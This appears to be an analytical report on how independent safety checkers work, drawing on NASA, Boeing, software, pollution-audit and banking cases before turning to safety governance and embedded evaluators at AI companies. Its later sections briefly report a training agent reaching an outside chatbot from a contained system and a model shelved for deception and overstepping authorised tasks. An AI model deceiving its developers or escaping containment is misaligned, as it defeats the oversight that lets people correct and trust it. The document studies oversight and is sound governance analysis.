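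Problems also went unreported. In 1985, after a flight on which gas had eroded the seals of a booster's nozzle much more deeply than anyone expected, Marshall placed a formal constraint on the next six launches. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, but it did not. In 1983, the safety director in Houston had proposed shortening the list of problems that centres such as Marshall had to report, to streamline the system.

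Managers also rejected the engineers' advice to delay the launch. According to the Rogers Commission, managers at NASA and Thiokol were slow to see that the joint's design was faulty, did not fix it once they knew, and came to accept the danger.

More independent safety staff might have noticed the trend. But the last warning came from the builder's engineers, who understood the joint very well and had no power to stop the launch. An independent safety office could have supported them only if it had that power.

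### Columbia and the programme that bought its own safety

The Rogers Commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency, headed by someone who reported to NASA's top official. NASA created the office within months. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, found that the office's head never received direct authority over safety work. Safety staff at NASA's centres also continued to get most of their funding from the programmes they oversaw. Congress's auditors had pointed this out in 1990 and recommended central funding, but NASA did not introduce it.

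The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from the centres, so its budget determined how much checking it got. One manager in Houston represented his centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at key points in the safety process. Before each launch he had to give a supposedly independent assessment of his own activities.

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers formed a team to assess the damage and asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the team had to prove that the crew was in danger without pictures that could have shown the damage. The engineers relied on a computer model for debris, but this piece was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the managers' meeting, and emails from other worried engineers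 never reached the managers. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

NASA knew that foam had struck Columbia's wing, but it did not find out how bad the damage was, mainly because managers refused to look. Engineers' concerns were also lost as they passed up the hierarchy. Safety staff were on the team assessing the damage and at the managers' meetings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that they were "largely silent" and blamed this on their lack of resources and capability independent of the programme.

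The board proposed an independent technical authority because it thought a stronger safety office would not be enough. This engineering body would own the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

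Waivers were central to the proposal because NASA used so many. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed for ten years. If the programme can waive its own rules, an inspector who checks whether it follows them will find nothing wrong.

The board took the idea partly from the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In that programme, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, not only a separate safety office. These engineers are independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

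The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it had verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures come from the corporation's own briefing, and they don't show how much the checks contributed to the gap. The Air Force and commercial customers may have used different rockets, and the Air Force could have spent more on every part of the process.

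### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that every new type of American airliner is safe, but it doesn't examine every part itself. It authorises some Boeing employees to approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. These authorised representatives know the aircraft well and work beside its designers. They are embedded checkers, on Boeing's payroll but with a duty to the FAA.

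Boeing designed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

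The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, shows that authorised representatives knew of several of the problems:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
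- In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In 2016, a representative raised the danger of repeated activation. Colleagues at Boeing did not properly address the concerns raised in 2016, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

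Boeing's embedded checkers had found the problems that later contributed to both crashes but failed to report them to the FAA. Boeing also failed to act on the problems they raised internally. The committee noted that not all of the checkers' failures to report broke the FAA's rules.

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived "undue pressure", and 80% of that group had perceived it in more than one situation. Among all respondents, 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported such pressure. Boeing's chief executive later stressed to Congress that 97% understood how to report it, but knowing the procedure is little help to someone who is afraid of the consequences. The survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, as Bloomberg noted, so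 it does not show that pressure was unusually high on the MAX.

Later surveys found less concern, but they used different questions, so they can't show a trend. The Daily Herald's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reported that 35% of the Boeing employees surveyed by the FAA in 2021 raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. The head of the FAA office overseeing Boeing wrote that the company's structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", in a letter quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021). In a later Boeing-commissioned survey, 24.1% of respondents expressed some concern, and Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reported that concerns seemed to be lessening.

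The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, ordered by Congress and published in February 2024, drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. By then Boeing had moved its authorised representatives, more than 1,000 people, into a separate unit within its safety organisation. The panel concluded that the change had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions on pay and furlough ranking.

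Some engineers in the unit said they rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite the change "on paper". Managers outside the unit also took part in the yearly audits of its engineers' work. Boeing had training and policies to protect the representatives, but had no measurements of whether these worked when the panel asked for them. The panel made 53 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

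The FAA also failed, although it is independent of Boeing in management and budget. That independence did not protect its technical experts from their own managers, who sometimes overruled them and sided with Boeing, for instance on protecting the 787 airliner from lightning. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason for colleagues not to report them. The House committee called the result regulatory capture.

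### Testers in software companies

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Independent Verification and Validation* (James Arthur and colleagues, 1999) reports a controlled experiment in which two groups developed the same software system from the same requirements. One group had an independent team checking its work throughout, and the other did not. The group with independent checkers found faults earlier, spent less time removing them and produced a more robust system.

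Nobody in this experiment had a launch or career at stake, so it measured only whether people found problems. It also compared having an independent team with having none, so the benefit may have come from the extra people rather than their independence. A third group with the same number of checkers under the developers' own manager would have separated the two explanations. With only one group on each side, a single talented programmer could have made much of the difference.

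A much larger study, *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008) by Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili, looked at how a company's structure affects the faults that reach customers. It covered 3,404 program files in Microsoft's Windows Vista, which has more than 50 million lines of code. For each file, the researchers counted how many engineers had worked on it and how many of those had since left. They also recorded how far up the organisation chart they had to go to find one manager responsible for most of the changes.

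Measures like these predicted which files would be prone to failure after release better than measures of the code itself did. About 86% of the files they flagged were failure-prone, and they flagged about 84% of all failure-prone files. A model based on code complexity flagged only about 66%. Files tended to fail more when many people from distant parts of the company had changed them.

Nagappan and his colleagues did not study whether testers were independent. Their results are a reason for caution about spreading responsibility for building something across many groups, not about having a second group check it. Problems in the software may also have caused some of the organisational complexity, since managers send more engineers to the parts of a system that are already in trouble. Still, a company that adds a separate safety group and lets it rewrite parts of the product would add to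 the kind of complexity associated with failures in Vista.

Microsoft built Windows Vista with large numbers of dedicated testers. In 2014 it cut many of these jobs and gave much of the work to developers. In October 2018 it had to withdraw an update to Windows 10 because it deleted some users' files. A few volunteer testers had reported missing files before the release, but Microsoft received thousands of other reports and failed to get these to someone who would recognise their importance. It then added a way for testers to say how severe a problem was. A dedicated tester might have got the warning to the right person, but Microsoft's products also had serious faults when it employed more dedicated testers.

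Yahoo's executives told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that developers made fewer errors after the company got rid of its quality assurance team, because the developers knew that nobody would catch their mistakes. These executives had made the decision to remove the team, and they published no comparison with teams that kept their testers. Yahoo could also correct a faulty web page within minutes, while Microsoft could not restore a file that its update had deleted.

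Google combined embedded and independent checking. *How Google Tests Software* (2012) explains that developers were responsible for the quality of their own code. Test engineers worked with product teams every day but reported to a separate organisation that lent them out. They had the developers' detailed knowledge without depending on a product manager for promotion. The book was written by three people who had worked on testing at Google, and it does not measure how well the system worked.

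### Who pays the auditor? A trial in Gujarat

The best evidence about independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with Gujarat's pollution regulator, and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a new system that ran for two years. The rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In the new system:

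- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Independent engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system, so the economists could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

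Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time, with the same skills and equipment, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where they were assigned randomly and paid centrally. That largely rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest people.

Plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most. Honest reports mattered because the regulator could punish serious violations, for example by closing a plant. If the regulator had ignored the audits, plants would have had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

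In Gujarat, auditors knew how to measure smoke, so the failure was in reporting. Random assignment removed the threat of losing a client, and central pay removed the plant's control of the fee. But the trial introduced all the changes together, except for the accuracy bonus, so its results don't separate the effect of independence from that of the repeat measurements. A company that pays its checkers from a central budget but never repeats any of their work is using only part of what the trial tested.

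### Risk managers in banks

Banks employ risk managers to stop traders and lenders from taking bets that could ruin the bank. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much standing risk managers had at large American banks between 1995 and 2010. Their index included whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five highest-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

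Banks with stronger risk management before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses. Their operating results and share prices also held up better. Over the whole period, banks with higher risk-management scores in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

Cautious directors might both appoint a senior risk officer and avoid risky loans, so the appointment might reflect their caution more than it makes the bank safer. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem but could not assign risk officers to banks at random. Their index is most informative about whether banks acted on warnings, because a risk officer paid nearly as much as the chief executive is much harder to ignore than a junior one but probably understands loans no better.

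### The case against separate checkers

Separate checkers often see a design only after the builders have made hundreds of decisions that depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which wanted safety oversight to be more independent, also found that NASA's system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design.

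Independent checkers also know less than the teams they check. The board observed that the shuttle programme "almost always has more information and analytic capability" than the NASA safety staff who challenge it at a meeting. At Boeing, an authorised representative was asking about the MCAS sensor in 2015, but the FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. Without embedded checkers, perhaps nobody with a duty to the public would have asked about the sensor before the aircraft flew.

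Separation can discourage people from talking. The FAA panel heard that after Boeing set up its separate unit, some designers and authorised representatives hesitated to have ordinary technical discussions about whether a design met the regulations, because an argument might count as interference under the rules against pressure.

The third objection is that builders check less when they know someone else will do it, as Yahoo's executives believed. Suppose a development team with no checker misses 10 of every 100 faults. If an independent checker catches 80% of those, only 2 reach customers. If the developers relax and miss 30, 6 reach customers, which is still fewer than 10. But a checker who uses the developers' own tests and assumptions might catch only 30% of the faults they miss. If the developers then relax a little and miss 20, 14 reach customers, more than if there were no checker.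 So the less technical independence a checker has, the more dangerous it is for developers to rely on them.

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. The Aerospace Corporation starts its reviews while engineers are still writing a rocket's requirements and continues until after the flight, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The Navy's reactor programme regularly moves key headquarters staff into field posts so that they know the equipment. Google's testers sat with developers but had a manager elsewhere. These organisations kept the checkers' pay and authority separate from the builders while giving them access to the details. This takes more staff, because the independent checkers have to be there from the first design meeting to the last test.

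### Which evidence is strongest?

The table ranks the evidence by how well it shows that independence, and not something else, caused the difference.

| Evidence | What it compares | Where the check failed, or which part the study tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audit trial | 473 plants, about half of them in the new system at random | Reporting |
| Arthur and colleagues' software experiment | Two groups building the same system | Finding |
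| Ellul and Yerramilli's bank study | Many banks over 16 years, with statistical adjustments | Mostly acting |
| Vista study | 3,404 files in one product | Neither reporting nor acting; it predicts faults that checks missed |
| Challenger and Columbia investigations | Nothing; each examines one accident | Finding, reporting and acting |
| 737 MAX investigation | Nothing; it examines two related accidents | Reporting and acting |
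| Yahoo's and Microsoft's changes | The same company before and after | Finding at Yahoo; reporting at Microsoft |

The software experiment ranks second because the experimenters decided which group had independent checkers. But it had only two groups, so the bank study, which has far more data, is almost as persuasive. The Vista study predicts failures very well but does not test independence.

The accident investigations rank low because investigators only go where something has gone wrong. NASA's safety offices had much the same weaknesses during the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger, and all of those crews returned safely. A survey of successful projects might find many other safety offices that depended on the people they checked. But the investigations show in far more detail than any of the statistical studies how a warning gets lost, because investigators could read the emails,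 see who was in the meeting and ask why nobody spoke.

The Gujarat trial has its own limits as a guide to more complicated products. Measuring smoke is routine and the law already set a limit, so an honest auditor only had to write down the reading. NASA's safety staff had to decide whether a damaged seal or a piece of foam was dangerous, and people who evaluate AI models have to judge behaviour for which there may be no agreed limit. Paying checkers from a central pool makes them freer to say what they think, but it doesn't make them more likely to be right when the problem is hard to find.

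## Who checks the models at an AI company, and to whom they report

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published rules for reporting test findings to someone who can delay a launch. At all three, the staff who test a model advise the executives or senior committees who decide whether to launch it.

### From test result to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A release decision has four steps:

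1. Evaluation staff run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. They decide nothing, but a lot depends on their skill, because a model looks safer than it is if testers fail to bring out what it can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, judges whether the protections are good enough, and recommends what to do.
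3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has the final say on a few matters, such as whether the framework covers an ambiguous case, but it has little formal power over the release itself. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its recommendations or decide without its advice, since under the rules it has no ability to "filibuster". They also appoint its members and chair for one-year terms, so they can replace members whose recommendations they dislike.

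However, a chief executive who overruled the group would have to expect colleagues to find out. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material.

A mistake by the advisory group may be more dangerous than a decision to overrule it. If the group wrongly finds that a model is below the threshold, it can recommend that nothing more be done, and then no executive has to take responsibility for accepting a risk.

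OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and conclude that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The advisory group's recommendation may therefore depend partly on what another company has done.

The board committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, has joined Zico Kolter on the committee. Directors who can judge technical evidence for themselves depend less on what managers tell them. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release. But the Foundation's board and the company's board have the same chair, Bret Taylor, so the people overseeing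 the company are not entirely separate from those running it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave a safety official more formal power. Under the version that took effect in May 2025, staff wrote a report on a new model's capabilities and, where necessary, another on its safeguards, and colleagues and outside experts commented. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decided together whether to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so some of these steps may have changed.

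On a plain reading, the Responsible Scaling Officer could block a release that the chief executive wanted, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer. He understood the models very well, but he was judging the work of an organisation he helped to run.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework lists dangerous capability levels and sets earlier warning points for each. When a model reaches a warning point, staff draw up a response plan for senior councils to approve. The possible councils are DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google-wide Trust and Compliance Council. Before a release, a governance body must also accept the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough.

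A council makes it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push a model through, and the Google-wide council is outside the laboratory that built the model. But because the framework doesn't specify which council has to approve which model, outsiders can't tell who was responsible for a particular decision.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
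| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff and outside experts who comment on the reports | Staff who prepare the plan and safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more senior councils |
| Who is above them | Safety and Security Committee; the board can reverse the decision | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which hear of the decision first | A Google-wide council, if it takes part |

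### Who stopped OpenAI's models in 2026?

OpenAI held back its models several times between August and October 2026, just after putting its safety teams under a research executive. These decisions are the best available test of whether safety staff inside a research organisation can still stop a model.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was halting any Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, after the attack on Hugging Face and the Astra results. OpenAI did not say who decided to slow Astra, and press reports attributed the two-week pause only to the company.

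A rule written in advance probably explains much of what happened in August. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. Evaluators only had to produce convincing evidence, and their managers then could not have carried on as before without breaking a published promise. According to Constantin, OpenAI also tightened its controls in June as its models neared the highest threshold for biology.

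But the rule was unfinished. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite only on August 18, eleven days after the Astra announcement. Managers could therefore decide how much work to halt, and they halted some of it.

The August changes also gave staff a way to stop a run without going through the advisory group. According to Fortune (2026), new monitoring tools would alert the safety, security and research teams to worrying behaviour. If those teams could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run immediately.

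The slow response on September 20, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, is discouraging evidence about that procedure. If the new rule was already in force, staff had the authority to stop the job and took far too long to use it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Who ordered the pause is not publicly known. Safety staff would not have needed much influence to get it, because a model had just reached the internet from a system meant to contain it.

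OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is better evidence. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Misalignment is not one of the framework's three tracked capabilities, so OpenAI's leaders probably had more freedom to release this model than they had with Astra in August. OpenAI still stopped the launch, even though Jain reported to a research executive.

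However, Jain's public explanation of the decision doesn't show that she made it. OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to be careful, because a deceptive model would have been very embarrassing so soon after the Hugging Face attack and before a stock-market listing. OpenAI also gave up little, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

These events show that a company can stop a model while its safety staff work inside research. But in none of them are safety staff known to have objected to a launch the head of research wanted and prevailed, so there is no evidence here that they can stop a model against their own managers' wishes.

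Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded to the August pause by arguing that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. That may be true, but Anthropic was assessing its own guardrails.

### An auditor who answers to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), by AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, proposes that directors use internal auditors to check such claims. Internal auditors examine whether a company's risk-management procedures work. They report to the board, usually through a committee, so the chief executive can't quietly keep their findings from the directors.

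Schuett draws on a model from corporate governance that divides responsibility for risk into three "lines". In an AI company, the first line is the people who train and sell models, who have to manage the risks they create. Safety specialists are the second line, and they help and challenge the first. Auditors are the third line and check the other two. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs in the second line because management appoints it and it helps make the decisions that an auditor would review.

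An internal auditor could review ten past releases without repeating every test. They could look up whether the advisory group received the Capabilities Report before the decision, whether the promised safeguards were in place at launch, and who accepted any remaining risk. They could also take every alert from September and compare the time taken to stop the job with the 30-minute rule. Employees would find it harder to dismiss these findings as a difference of opinion about AI risk.

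Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers. At OpenAI, staff can report suspected breaches of the framework through an internal procedure. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's recent dismissals of staff show the danger of leaving such complaints to the company. OpenAI disputes Koch's account of the dismissals. An auditor answering to the board could examine both sides' evidence without the approval of the managers involved.

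Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture auditors, and that an auditor who doesn't understand the technology will miss bad practices. The last problem is serious in AI because most of the people best able to judge a training run work for the companies that train models.

The auditors could be employees or an outside firm. Gomez and colleagues (December 2025) treat this as a trade-off between access and independence. An employee can read internal messages, attend meetings and learn which official procedures people ignore. An outsider has less to lose by giving the board bad news, but may see only what managers choose to show.

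Neither in-house nor outside auditors are always the better choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company's models have 100 serious weaknesses. In-house auditors find 80 but report only 60% of them because they worry about their careers, so the board hears of 48. Outside auditors find 50 and report 96%, so the board also hears of 48. The company can improve either arrangement. If the board takes control of the in-house auditors' pay and they then report 80% of what they find, it hears of 64. If outside auditors get better access and find 70, it hears of about 67. A company can also combine the two, with a small permanent team that knows where to look and outside specialists who check its work.

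### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter asks companies to assign four responsibilities for severe risks:

- Oversight means supervising how the company manages these risks. A board committee can do this, or another suitably independent body.
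- Ownership means managing the risks day to day. It belongs to executives whose work creates them, such as the heads of research and product.
- Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking on them. The code's example is a chief risk officer.
- Assurance means telling the oversight body whether the whole process works. Internal auditors do this, with outside help where appropriate.

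Companies must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

In the arrangement presumed adequate under the code, the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. Safety researchers can still work inside the research organisation, but the executive who monitors its risks has to be outside it.

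Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, would not meet that condition, and neither would Kaplan if he still held both his posts at Anthropic. The companies may have assigned the role to someone else, or may argue that a different arrangement works just as well.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for regulators, assigns EU oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU. The summary does not name an executive for support and monitoring or a head of assurance. It lists the head of preparedness among those who can propose changes, although Dylan Scandinaro left that post in July 2026. Companies need to update such documents when they reorganise so that people can tell who has taken over each duty.

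### Outside assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside organisations mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Testing the finished model also shows little about how a company monitors its own use of AI or responds to an alarm.

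Companies also had considerable control over what assessors published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts under which assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish and had to keep the terms of the agreement confidential. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

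In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had this access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

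OpenAI's four assessors have narrower assignments, according to their own announcements and the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
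| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Its own interpretability researchers and software; findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only |

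Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

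Such limits would have hampered the investigations of NASA and Boeing, which relied on emails and interviews. An assessor who can read test results but not staff messages may find out what a model did without learning that an engineer had predicted it.

Publication rights have improved since 2025. Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential, and these explanations will at least let readers know that something is missing.

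Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, since such models can do serious harm before release. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes directly to the committee. For six weeks, Transluce will therefore do part of the job that Schuett wants internal auditors to do permanently.

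OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a rule, since publishing that mainly harms the managers.

The assessors' financial independence varies. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's position is more awkward. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire refused, but Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. In every case the company chose its own assessors, as factories did under Gujarat's old audit system.

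OpenAI's terms include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which are minimum waits before someone moves between a checker and the company it checks. AI safety needs such rules because the field is small and people often change employers, so an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI soon has a reason to judge the company leniently.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. None of the four organisations can stop a model; they can only give the board, OpenAI's researchers or the public a better reason to ask for a delay.

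### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. American regulators have long kept teams of examiners in the offices of the largest banks, where they read internal documents and question employees throughout the year.

Comparing METR to bank examiners makes it sound more powerful than it is. Examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank can't refuse them entry or choose examiners from a friendlier agency. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and has no power to order changes. It can, however, publish its findings, while the law keeps most bank examination findings secret.

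Examination seems to make banks safer. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied a regional regulator of savings institutions that moved its office from Arkansas to Texas in 1983. Many experienced examiners didn't move with it, so examinations became less frequent. The institutions it supervised then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. Because the move had nothing to do with how risky these institutions were, these results are unusually good evidence that examinations had been restraining them.

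But examiners can become too sympathetic to the banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. His 2009 report described excessive deference to banks and a fear of speaking up. One employee told Beim that within three weeks of starting the job, they had seen regulatory capture set in.

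The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 as part of its attempt to improve, and she examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for poor performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right. The pressure she described came more from her own managers than from the bank.

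A larger study also suggests that an examiner's employer matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares state and federal examiners, who are required to take turns inspecting the same banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. Because the banks were the same, the difference must have come from the regulators. State examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy, and the study found no sign that they went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

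This evidence suggests that METR's managers need as much scrutiny as the six people at Anthropic. METR depends on AI companies for the access that makes its reports valuable, and no law obliges Anthropic to renew its invitation after a harsh report. METR's managers might soften a finding to keep that access, even if the staff on site wanted to publish it.

METR has some protection because it also works at OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on one company and can compare the two. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly, an uncomfortable finding that NPR said had alarmed people in the field. But the finding also made Anthropic's models look capable, so reporting that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety rules would be a harder test of METR's independence.

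## How safety staff gain or lose influence over product decisions

A safety team can have the right to review every launch and still change very few of them. An embedded researcher can sit in every design meeting and do no better. David Woods, a specialist in accidents at Ohio State University, had to think about why when Congress was examining NASA's plans for its safety office after the loss of Columbia. Congressional staff asked him how to design one that worked. His answer, in *How to design a safety organization* (2006), was that it should meet four requirements:

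- Independent: it challenges what senior managers assume about risk.
- Involved: it takes part in everyday decisions, such as whether to waive a technical standard or what counts as an anomaly.
- Informed: it finds out how people actually do the work, which may differ from what managers imagine.
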